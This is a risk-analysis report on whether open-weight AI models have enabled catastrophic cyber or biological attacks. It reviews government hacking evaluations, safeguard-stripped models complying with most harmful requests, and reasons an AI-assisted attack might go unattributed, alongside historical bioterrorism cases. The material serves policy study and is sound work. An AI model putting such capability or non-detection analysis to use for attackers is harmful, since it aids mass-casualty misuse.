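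The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give the rival models the same dangerous training. OpenAI may still have underestimated the worst that gpt-oss could do, because the training sets were fairly small and the tools simple. An attacker with better data might get more out of the model. OpenAI also judged its own model against a threshold it had set.

Even so, this is the best evidence that open-weight models had not reached High by August 2025. OpenAI placed o3 below High, the most dangerous version of gpt-oss it could make was roughly as good as o3 or a little worse, and the other open models were no better. The argument depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly, and it supports few conclusions about the following year.

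### Hacking tests in 2026

Less than a year after that study, an open-weight model completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models released from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months. The newer estimate comes from 70 separate tasks, ranging from those a technically minded beginner could do to those that need ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

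The longer figure comes from simulated networks, in which a model must carry out a whole attack. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model even when it was new, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than the headline range suggests. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

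Cost was not much of an obstacle. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for either Opus model. TeamT5 may be right that Kimi K3 is too expensive for hackers, but slightly weaker models are cheap.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) independently reached a similar estimate of the lag. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release, with hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6 and general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Newer closed models were well ahead. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 percent.

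The two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested the next leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, just before Moonshot published the weights in late July. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step route through it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

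Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. That is a serious ability, but it is far from catastrophic misuse. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a route through it.

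The most serious result on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it on 20 on average. By the rule of three, zero successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 percent.

Kimi K3 soon lost its lead to Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The security firm Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios that each required a chain of attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks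 in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

Irregular's earlier report, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), found that the previous version could handle difficult individual techniques but solved none of the multi-stage scenarios, because it often started well and then failed to follow through. Scores that Z.ai published for GLM-5.3 suggest that some of this weakness remains. In a timed test of attack development described by the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 had finished 105 tasks after two hours and 130 after six, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 had finished 181 and 247. The extra four hours increased GLM-5.3's total by 24 percent and Mythos 5's by 36 percent.

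Estimates of how close GLM-5.3 is to the best closed models vary with the test. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos. Z.ai's own results on ExploitBench show a much wider gap, with GLM-5.3 scoring 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scoring 78.0 percent. AsiaOne reports an estimate from CAISI's parent agency that GLM-5.3 trails the leading American systems by around four months.

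Measuring open models' lag in months can be misleading, because closed models do not improve at a steady pace. In April 2026, when AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, it saw some of the largest jumps since its testing began. Just after such a jump, a four-month lag leaves open models far behind, but a few months later the same lag may mean that they have caught up with it. Open models seem to have caught up in this way over the summer. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, close to the 57 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although the testers ran the benchmark differently.

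### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot deliberately limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released as open weights in November 2026. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and from the practice tasks used in later training, while keeping general programming skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without these precautions.

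The share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent, but K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor because general progress in programming more than made up for the missing data. This is probably unavoidable to some extent, since finding flaws in programs requires much the same skill as writing good programs.

OpenAI got a similar result in biology when it roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training. Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on biology scores. Removing data could still work, since OpenAI kept about half of the material and Moonshot had to preserve programming skills. But neither company reduced its model's abilities enough to change when exposure began.

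Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit rises whenever another developer releases a better model, so it slows the spread of new hacking abilities but sets no permanent cap on those abilities in open models.

### Biology results are scarcer

The hacking tests of 2026 have few equivalents in biology, perhaps because biological results are harder to check. Testers can check automatically whether a model has broken into a simulated network, but they need a laboratory or expert estimates to judge whether its advice would produce a virus. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag applies only to hacking.

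The available results suggest that open-weight models lag closed ones by a few months. The safety non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on GPQA and the closed Opus 4.8 scored 90.9 percent. The difference is well within the margin of error, and when every leading model scores above 90 percent, GPQA scores are no longer much help in judging which is more dangerous.

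Outside biology, Anthropic found that open models were behind the best closed ones on simulated tasks in intelligence and weapons development, but often still reached "concerning" levels. Anthropic has some interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with open ones. But the government institutes also found that open models were behind in hacking.

High scores on biology tests may overstate a model's ability. One frontier model scored 43.8 percent on a troubleshooting test where experts scored 22.1 percent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, which cites this result, warns that training data may include questions similar to those in a test, that developers can train a model to do well on a test without improving the underlying skill, and that written answers may not predict success in a laboratory. The eight-week laboratory trial is a good reason to take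 the last warning seriously.

Open-weight models trained on biological data matter here too. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, learned from DNA instead of text and can generate new sequences. As a precaution, its developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. A model like this gives no explanations in words, and its users have to know what to ask for and then make and test the result. It could therefore help a skilled team much more than a novice, and thresholds based on novices do not cover it. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), a paper on how to test such models, appeared eight months after Evo 2.

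### Whether the models comply

Other tests measure whether a model will help with harmful requests. Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation behind the tracker of AI-assisted plots, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. About a third of the responses gave help beyond what a web search would return. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time, and another 15 percent of the time they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. Every request was a single message with no second attempt, so a persistent user would probably get more help.

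The open models with intact safeguards were not consistently less safe than the closed ones. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked with Anthropic's Claude as the safest. But the sample also included two models whose safeguards had been removed, and these complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Falcon3's safeguards therefore offer little protection against someone willing to alter the model or download an altered copy.

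CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, while SaferAI reported no refusals. The results probably differ because the two groups set different kinds of task. When CAISI asked the model to develop an attack as a technical exercise, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused either. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than American models and less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI measured whether it answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right.

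A model that complies with every request may still be useless to an attacker. The retrained Llama 2 of 2023 nearly always complied, but it lacked expertise in virology. People have been able to get open-weight models without working safeguards ever since, so if an attack became possible in 2026 that wasn't possible in 2023, the explanation would be the increase in the models' capabilities rather than their compliance.

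### When exposure began

The table gives the earliest open-weight model that the tests suggest was good enough for each of several purposes.

| What an attacker would need from the model | Earliest open-weight model | Exposure by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to a trained person's questions, without refusals | Llama 2, July 2023 | 3 years 4 months |
| Hacking puzzles at about the level of Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 1 year 4 months |
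| Biology help at the level OpenAI treated as High | Probably a model from the first half of 2026 | 5 to 11 months |
| An unaided attack on a small, weakly defended network, at least occasionally | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4 months |
| Several different multi-stage attacks, at least occasionally | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 3 months |
| The reliability of the best closed models | None | None |

The biology date is the least certain because no published test after August 2025 directly compares an open model with the High threshold. The date is extrapolated from ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI began treating as High in July 2025. Zhang cites a later Epoch AI estimate that open models trail by six months to a year, which would put an equivalent open model between January and July 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025, which suggests that open models had reached ChatGPT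 Agent's level by June 2026 at the latest, provided that their biology kept pace with their general ability. Treating a model as High also doesn't show that a novice could build a weapon with it, so real exposure may have started later or may not have started at all.

Open models could plausibly have mattered to novices seeking biological weapons for no more than about a quarter of the 40 months since Llama 2. For attackers who want a model to carry out an intrusion by itself, the share is about a tenth. If suitable models had existed for 11 months and enabled catastrophic attacks at an average rate of one a year, there would be a 40 percent chance of having seen none. With only three months of such models, the chance would be 78 percent.

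Some hackers take up new models quickly. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported nine days after GLM-5.2's release that Russian-language forum users were discussing how to misuse it. A biological attack would take much longer to prepare, and one that someone began planning with GLM-5.2 in June could easily still be unfinished.

The full 40 months are relevant only to attackers who already had most of the necessary skills and could have benefited from a mediocre assistant. The absence of attacks by such people is some evidence that early open models did not give them decisive help, or that very few of them were trying. It provides almost no evidence about what a novice could do with GLM-5.3.

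## Whether a catastrophic attack could go unrecognised

An open-weight model could have helped cause a catastrophe without the public record showing its role, because people misunderstood what had happened. A case enters the record only if someone notices the harm, realises that it was deliberate, finds out that an AI model helped, and identifies the model as open-weight. Suppose the chances of these steps are 99, 90, 60 and 70 percent, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. All four would then succeed only about 37 percent of the time, even though someone would almost always notice the harm.

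### Noticing the harm

Mass illness is hard to miss, even when officials get its cause wrong. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. The first letters were postmarked September 18, and officials announced the first case on October 4. That patient was the first in the United States since 1976 to have the inhaled form of the disease, according to *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001*, so one diagnosis was enough to start a national investigation. The letters infected at least 22 people and killed five of them, less than half this report's casualty threshold for a catastrophe.

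Salmonella poisoning, a much more common disease, also attracted attention quickly when it made 751 people ill in the autumn of 1984 in The Dalles, an Oregon town of about 10,500 people. According to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025), the first cases appeared on September 9. Local doctors identified the bacterium within four days, and the authorities closed every salad bar in town on September 25.

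A catastrophic attack is more likely to go unrecognised during a war, when many people are already sick or dying. In 1939 Unit 731, Japan's biological warfare programme, sent 2,000 shells containing salmonella to the front in Manchuria. It is still unclear how many casualties they caused, since poor conditions were already making soldiers ill. Estimates of the casualties from the unit's later attacks in China range from tens of thousands to 400,000.

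### Recognising an attack

Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had a commune nearby, caused the outbreak in The Dalles by deliberately contaminating food in ten restaurants. They hoped to keep voters at home during a county election. But in November 1984 investigators blamed poor food handling. That explanation fitted the evidence badly, because the same strain had turned up in different foods at different restaurants, and people who ordered takeaway or attended banquets at the affected restaurants had stayed well.

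On February 28, 1985, Congressman James Weaver argued in the House of Representatives that the outbreak was sabotage and pointed to the commune's medical laboratory. Many people called him paranoid. Members of the commune confessed about a year after the attack, when it was collapsing under several criminal investigations. Investigators then found an open vial of salmonella there that matched the outbreak strain. Without the confessions, officials might still attribute the largest bioterrorist attack in American history to poor hygiene.

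An attacker who used a disease that already circulates could cause the same confusion today. Anthropic makes this point about chikungunya, the virus in one of the grant applications that its filters blocked. A larger death toll would bring a more thorough investigation but would not guarantee an answer. Scientists were still arguing about the origin of COVID-19 years after the first cases, although the serious argument is over whether it came from animals or a laboratory accident, rather than a deliberate attack.

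Failed attacks are much easier to miss. In the summer of 1993, the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of its eight-storey building in Kameido, Tokyo. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reconstructs what the neighbours and officials knew. Residents complained about a foul smell on June 29. By July 1 they could see mist coming from the roof, and they made 118 complaints that day. Officials photographed the mist, collected some of the fluid running down the wall and refrigerated it. They didn't test it for microbes because they didn't know the group was working on biological weapons.

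The group had used a vaccine strain that is generally harmless to healthy people, and nobody is known to have caught anthrax. The incident was largely forgotten until the group released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and police began a thorough investigation. In May 1996, almost three years after the mist was released, the public learned what it was. Scientists confirmed that the fluid contained anthrax only after they received the last remaining sample in November 1999.

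Aum Shinrikyo's failed attack at Kameido came to light because the group later carried out a successful one on the subway. If the group had given up after Kameido, the release might have been known only as a complaint about a smell. According to *Anthrax revisited*, even after the subway attack Japanese authorities uncovered only a small fragment of the group's biological programme.

### Sabotage that looks like a fault

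Cyberattacks can remain hidden even longer, because broken equipment and wrong results have many innocent causes. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, became public in July 2010. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that an earlier version had been circulating since at least November 2007, when someone submitted it to a public malware scanning service. Its developers had registered a control server as early as November 2005. This version was designed to close valves at the plant while replaying false readings.

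The security company Symantec eventually found the 2007 version during a routine search of its own malware database (UPI, 2013). McDonald and colleagues could not tell whether that version had done any damage. They also knew of other versions that nobody had recovered.

Another sabotage program, fast16, stayed unidentified for about two decades. It was built in 2005 to introduce small errors into the calculations of engineering and physics software. Someone uploaded part of it to the scanning service VirusTotal in October 2016, but the security firm SentinelOne did not identify it until April 2026. The Hacker News (2026) lists three simulation programs as likely targets but describes no confirmed damage.

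In Kameido and in both of these cyber cases, someone had collected the crucial evidence years before anyone understood it. The cyber cases are an imperfect guide to terrorism, because states usually want their sabotage to stay secret, whereas terrorists often want publicity. Whoever sent the anthrax letters stated in them what they contained. But the Rajneeshees wanted the outbreak to look natural, so terrorists will not always publicise an attack.

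Slow sabotage would also have trouble reaching the threshold unnoticed. A single incident that destroys more than $1 billion of property would bring in engineers, insurers and probably the police. They might blame a fault at first, but they would have strong reasons to keep investigating.

### Finding the model's part

Investigators can know within weeks that an attack has taken place and still need years to find out who did it and how. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that investigators of the 2001 anthrax letters spent more than 600,000 hours on the case, interviewed over 10,000 witnesses and carried out 80 searches. For a time they suspected a scientist whom genetic evidence later cleared.

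In 2007, new genetic tests traced the spores to a flask at an Army research institute. Investigators then examined the people with access to it, along with their home and work computers, and concluded that Bruce Ivins, the scientist who kept the flask, had sent the letters alone. He died in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) describes a review that found the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from.

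If the sender had used an AI model on a home computer, investigators would probably not have known until they searched that computer, about six years after the attack. Open-weight models have been widely available for only 40 months. With a closed model, the provider could have started searching its logs for questions about anthrax the day officials announced the first case.

Investigators may know that attackers used AI without knowing which model. After the July 2026 intrusion in Taiwan, for example, the security firm Dream knew what cover story the attackers had given the model but not which model it was. Open-weight models are harder to identify because people modify and republish them, often in several countries. Casper and colleagues list tracing models and their uses as one of the technical problems that researchers still have to solve.

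### What providers see and publish

Anthropic points out that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators used to uncover weapons work from recovered hardware and public sources. An AI company can now see some of this work as it happens, but only on its own service, so closed models are overrepresented in public reports of misuse.

If misuse of closed models is more likely to become public, attackers can appear to strongly prefer those models even when they have no preference. Suppose there are 100 cases of serious misuse, half with closed models and half with open-weight models running privately. If providers detect and publish 20 percent of the closed-model cases, and 2 percent of the private ones come out in some other way, the public will hear of ten cases involving closed models and one involving an open-weight model.

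Some private use of open-weight models becomes visible because the same people also use closed models. A consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic could ban the consultant's account but could not affect the system.

Providers also cannot always see who is using their models or for what. The covert platform that served virologists reached Claude through a "zero data retention" service, which is designed not to keep customers' requests. If someone uses a stolen access key, the logs initially show the wrong customer.

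Companies do not have to publish evidence of misuse they find. In September 2026 Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The absence of such reports before then was weak evidence that nothing had happened, even on closed models, because it partly reflected what companies chose to disclose.

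The same problem affects open-weight models when people use them through a developer's online service. Lee writes that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products.

### Seized devices and court files

Defenders of the null record can reply that investigators don't need a provider's logs. Police who seize an attacker's computer could find the model, since a capable one takes up many gigabytes, along with any conversations that the software running it may have saved. The files would also show which model it was. The DeepSeek cases support this, since the security firms TeamT5 and Unit 42 learned of them from the hackers' own files.

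The reply is most convincing for an attack that causes a catastrophe, which would get at least as much attention as the anthrax letters. But it depends on investigators having a suspect and that suspect's equipment. They may have neither if the attackers are abroad, work for a government or used a rented computer that no longer holds their data. Investigators also have to think of looking for a model and understand its importance, much as the officials in Kameido had to think of testing for microbes.

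Investigators' findings may also stay secret. The US Department of Justice left material from the grand jury and sealed court orders out of its anthrax summary, even though it published the summary more than eight years after the attack. A trial would usually reveal more, but trials take time, and some attackers die before trial.

The reply is much weaker for plots and failed attempts. Police may never open an investigation if the plotters give up. If they make an arrest, they may have enough evidence for a conviction without establishing what a model contributed, and prosecutors then have little reason to find out.

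### Rough chances of detection

No one has measured how often these steps succeed. The table gives rough judgements, based on the cases above, of the chance that the public would learn each fact within two years. Each percentage assumes that the previous step succeeded, and the last column is the product of all four. The first three rows describe attacks that meet the yardstick for a catastrophe.

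| Event involving a privately run open-weight model | Event noticed | Known to be deliberate | Model's part found | Known to be open-weight | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass poisoning or outbreak of a rare disease | Over 99% | 90–99% | 30–70% | 70–90% | 19–62% |
| Outbreak of a common disease | 95–99% | 50–90% | 30–70% | 70–90% | 10–56% |
| Destructive cyberattack | 90–99% | 80–95% | 40–80% | 30–70% | 9–53% |
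| Failed attempt of any kind | 5–50% | 20–70% | 20–60% | 50–90% | 0.1–19% |

A model's part in a biological attack could go undetected, as the low figures in the last column suggest, but there is no publicly known mass-casualty biological attack since July 2023, with or without AI. A hidden AI-enabled catastrophe would therefore have to be an attack that people either failed to notice or mistook for something natural. The chance that they would make neither error is at least 89 percent for a rare disease and 48 to 89 percent for a common one. Even the lowest of these figures only about doubles the earlier upper bound, from 0.88 attacks a year to 1.9.

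Bombings and shootings with more than 50 casualties still happen, and a model could have played an unreported part in one of them. But people have long carried out such attacks without AI, so an attacker who used a model could probably have managed without it. It is more plausible that a model has enabled a cyberattack without anyone discovering it, because a model can do technical work that the attacker can't, and the attacker may never be caught.

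Detection gaps matter most for failed attempts. If five groups had tried and failed to cause a catastrophe with an open-weight model since 2023, the public would probably know of at most one.

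## How rarely and how slowly terrorists and criminals adopt new weapons and tools

Terrorists have rarely tried to use biological weapons, and the few who tried have mostly failed. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998, revised until 2001) collects every publicly reported case from the twentieth century. It lists 54 allegations that a terrorist group took an interest in biological agents, and Carus could confirm 27 of them. Thirteen of the 27 were only threats or hoaxes. Eight groups acquired an agent, five used one or tried to, and only the Rajneeshees in Oregon made anyone ill. The survey's last revision predates the anthrax letters of 2001.

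The best recent count comes from a University of Maryland database described in *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025). It lists 593 ideologically motivated plots and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials since 1990, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Other researchers used different definitions and periods but found similar yearly averages.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Number | Average per year |
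|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Biological attacks and attempts | 1990 to mid-2024 | 28 | 0.8 |
| *From pandemics to preparedness* | Biological terrorist attacks | 1970–2019 | 33 | 0.7 |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* | Bioterrorism incidents | 1972–2014 | 42 | 1.0 |
| Binder | Chemical attacks and attempts | 1990 to mid-2024 | About 237 | 6.9 |
| *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* | Chemical terrorist incidents | 1970–2021 | 353 | 6.8 |

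These averages probably overstate the recent rate. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism* found that incidents peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between 3 and 5 a year in 2020 and 2021. In Binder's data, no year since 2017 has had more than ten events of any type, and all the attacks since 2021 took place in Ukraine and Russia.

Most of the biological cases were also far from catastrophic. About half of the biological events in Binder's database involved toxins, poisons made by living things that cannot spread from person to person. The database contains no biological attack or attempted attack with anything other than a toxin since 2011. By the rule of three, twelve and a half years without such an attempt suggest a rate of at most about 0.24 a year. Even at that rate, there would be a 44 percent chance of no attempts in the 3.4 years since Llama 2. The rarity of attempts could therefore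 explain by itself the absence of documented catastrophic misuse involving living pathogens, whatever the models can do. The database uses only public sources, so it misses plots that stayed secret.

The earlier examples therefore used a high figure when they assumed that 4 people a year seriously attempted a biological attack. Binder's database has about 4 biological events a year only if one includes abandoned plots and plots that the police stopped.

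### Why so few groups try

Few groups both want to cause mass casualties and can organise to do it. Most terrorists want something from a government or a population, and a massacre on the scale of an epidemic would lose them supporters and might kill their own people. Carus lists mass murder as an aim in four of the terrorist cases and describes two groups that clearly wanted it, Aum Shinrikyo and R.I.S.E. The two founders of R.I.S.E. wanted to kill most of humanity and start again. Other groups had narrower aims. The British group Dark Harvest, for example, dumped anthrax-contaminated soil outside a weapons laboratory to protest against the contamination of a Scottish island.

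Large insurgent groups have more money and territory than most terrorists, and at least 43 percent of the attacks in Binder's database took place during an insurgency. But these groups want weapons that work on a battlefield. They have repeatedly used crude chemical weapons but have shown only slight, exploratory interest in biological ones.

People who want to kill can switch to an easier weapon. Binder knows of 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, and in 12 of these they then planned a conventional attack. In 2016, for example, a British couple gave up on a poison and turned to a bomb. An AI model might keep some plotters from giving up, but they might also learn from it early on how hard the work is.

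Skill seems to matter less for crude chemical attacks. Binder identified 12 individuals who each killed at least five people with chemical, biological or similar materials, and who killed 203 people between them. All had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. A separate database of criminal cases, mostly from 2014 to 2023, contains 48 attacks that injured at least 3,180 people in total, an average of at least 66 per attack, though many of the injuries may have been minor. If someone used a chatbot to plan an attack like these, it would be hard to argue that the model had enabled it.

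### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of what a rich and determined group could do without AI. Shoko Asahara founded it as a yoga school in 1984. By the mid-1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia. Estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to over a billion. It recruited trained scientists, owned land and buildings where it could work in private, and, as a religious organisation, attracted little police attention.

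Aum Shinrikyo began its biological programme in 1990 under Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student who had worked on viruses. The group tried several times to spread botulinum toxin, and in 1993 it tried to spread anthrax, including at Kameido, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. After about three years of failure, it put most of its effort into chemical weapons.

Masami Tsuchiya, an organic chemist, ran Aum Shinrikyo's work on sarin, a nerve agent. According to common estimates, the group's chemical programme cost about $30 million. The group built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but accidents and leaks kept it from ever working as planned. In June 1994, members attacked the city of Matsumoto with sarin from a smaller laboratory, killing eight people and injuring several hundred. In March 1995, they attacked the Tokyo subway with an impure batch, made in a hurry because they expected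 a police raid, and killed 13 people.

Published casualty figures for the Tokyo subway attack differ widely. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* gives 5,500 non-fatal injuries, but that is roughly the number of people who went to hospital, and many of them had no signs of poisoning. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism* gives 7 deaths and 500 injuries, which fits the Matsumoto attack better than the Tokyo one.

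Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo. They concluded that chemical weapons were easier for such a group to develop than biological ones, and that spreading either kind effectively was another serious problem. The authority of the group's leader, Shoko Asahara, helped the work by keeping members loyal and silent after repeated failures. But he gave important jobs to people he trusted instead of people who knew the subject, and secrecy kept them from asking outsiders for help.

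An AI model would probably not have solved all of Aum's problems. A competent adviser could have told the group that its anthrax strain was generally harmless to healthy people. But its scientists had libraries and university contacts to consult and still did not correct the mistake, which suggests that information was only part of the difficulty. A private model might have helped with secrecy, since the scientists could have asked it questions without alerting anyone, but it could not have repaired a leaking plant.

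Aum also shows why a run of failures is poor evidence of safety. The group failed with biological weapons for years, then killed people with sarin about a year after starting serious work on the chemical. Even if Aum had been the only group of its kind in a century, the average rate would be little help in predicting the next one.

### A chain of difficult steps

Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson published a simple model in 2020 that explains why weak actors can be numerous and still carry out few biological attacks. An attacker has to complete $N$ steps in a row, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. Someone with more "power", meaning money, skill and equipment, has a better chance $p(x)$ at every step. If $n(x)$ people have power $x$, the expected number of attacks from them is

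$$n(x) \times p(x)^N$$

Sandberg and Nelson assumed that the number of actors falls steeply as power rises. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 20 percent chance of completing each step of an attack, and 10 strong actors each have a 90 percent chance. On average, about 2,000 weak actors and 9 strong ones would complete a one-step attack, but only about 3 weak actors and 6 strong ones would complete a five-step attack.

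| Number of steps | Expected attacks by weak actors | Expected attacks by strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 80 | 7.3 |

When an attack takes ten steps, practically all the danger comes from the ten strong actors, but when it takes three, most of the danger comes from the thousands of weak ones. A technology that removes steps can therefore change who poses most of the danger as well as how many attacks to expect.

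The hardest step limits how much help with the others can achieve. If someone has a 50 percent chance at each of four steps and a 1 percent chance at the fifth, the overall chance is about 0.06 percent. A model that made the first four steps certain would raise it sixteenfold, but only to 1 percent. The trials of AI assistance suggest that laboratory work is one such hard step for novices, since models improved their written plans far more than their finished experiments. *CBRN Terrorism* points to delivery as another. It judges that most of the 558 or more recorded incidents did not involve a true weapon of mass destruction, because such a weapon needs both the material and an effective way to spread it.

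Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use a related formula that multiplies the rate of attempted attacks by their success rate and severity. They think AI-assisted planning will probably raise the rate of attempts and the success rate. They are less sure about severity because the physical barriers to carrying out an attack remain.

### How long adoption has taken

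Terrorists and criminals have often taken longer to make effective use of a technology after its release than the time that has passed since Llama 2 came out. The dates below are approximate, and a use counts as "effective" if it killed people, brought in substantial money or became routine for a group.

| Technology | Available | First notable hostile use | Effective use | Lag to effective use |
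|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | 1867 | 1879, Russian revolutionaries attack the tsar's train | 1880, Winter Palace bombing kills 11 | 13 years |
| Suicide vehicle bombing | 1981, attack on the Iraqi embassy in Beirut | The same attack | 1983, Beirut barracks bombings kill about 300 | 2 years in Lebanon |
| Ready-to-fly camera drones | 2013 | 2014, Islamic State reconnaissance | 2016–2017, Islamic State drone attacks in Iraq | About 4 years |
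| The same drones, Mexican cartels | 2013 | By 2020 | 2021 | About 8 years |
| 3D-printed guns | 2013 | 2019, attacker in Halle, Germany, carries partly printed weapons | About 2021, insurgents in Myanmar | About 8 years |
| Ransomware paid in Bitcoin | 2009 | 2013, CryptoLocker | 2013 | Under 5 years |

Once a group has learned to use a technology, its use can grow very fast. Kempkey and colleagues report 5 cartel drone attacks in Mexico in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Someone who looked at the record in 2020, seven years after suitable drones went on sale, might have concluded that cartels had little use for them.

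Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, dates from 1989, when victims of the first known version had to mail payment to a post office box in Panama. Criminals had the basic idea for over twenty years before Bitcoin, which was invented for another purpose, gave them a convenient way to collect payment from strangers around the world. Collecting payment was the one difficult step in the risk chain that had held back the whole business.

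Suicide bombing spread slowly for reasons other than technology, since it required no new device. The Tamil Tigers adopted it in 1987 and Hamas in 1993. The Provisional IRA never did, although it had the explosives and the experience.

The table makes adoption look faster and more certain than it is, because it includes only technologies that terrorists or criminals eventually used. Scientists developed genetic engineering in 1973, and no terrorist group is publicly known to have harmed anyone with an engineered pathogen in the half century since. Nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation either, despite decades of warnings. Such cases have only a minimum lag, which grows every year, so an average of completed lags leaves them out. The dates can also make adoption look slower than it was, because the first use that became public may not have been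 the first.

### What makes a technology attractive

The historian Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that violent groups choose technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to obtain and carry, reliable, and useful for several purposes. Dynamite fits this description well, unlike a virus made in a laboratory. A small open-weight model running on a laptop fits most of it, but the largest models fit much less well because they need expensive computers or a hosting service.

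Terrorism researcher Adam Dolnik found that most terrorists prefer to repeat or slightly improve methods they know. Those who innovate usually have a particular reason, such as an ideology that calls for a new kind of attack, competition with a rival group, or security measures that have blocked the old method. Brian Jackson, another terrorism researcher, describes innovation as organisational learning, in which a group has to acquire, interpret, share and store knowledge. Written instructions are easy to copy, but much of what a skilled bomb-maker or microbiologist knows comes from practice, and a group can easily lose that knowledge when the person dies or is arrested.

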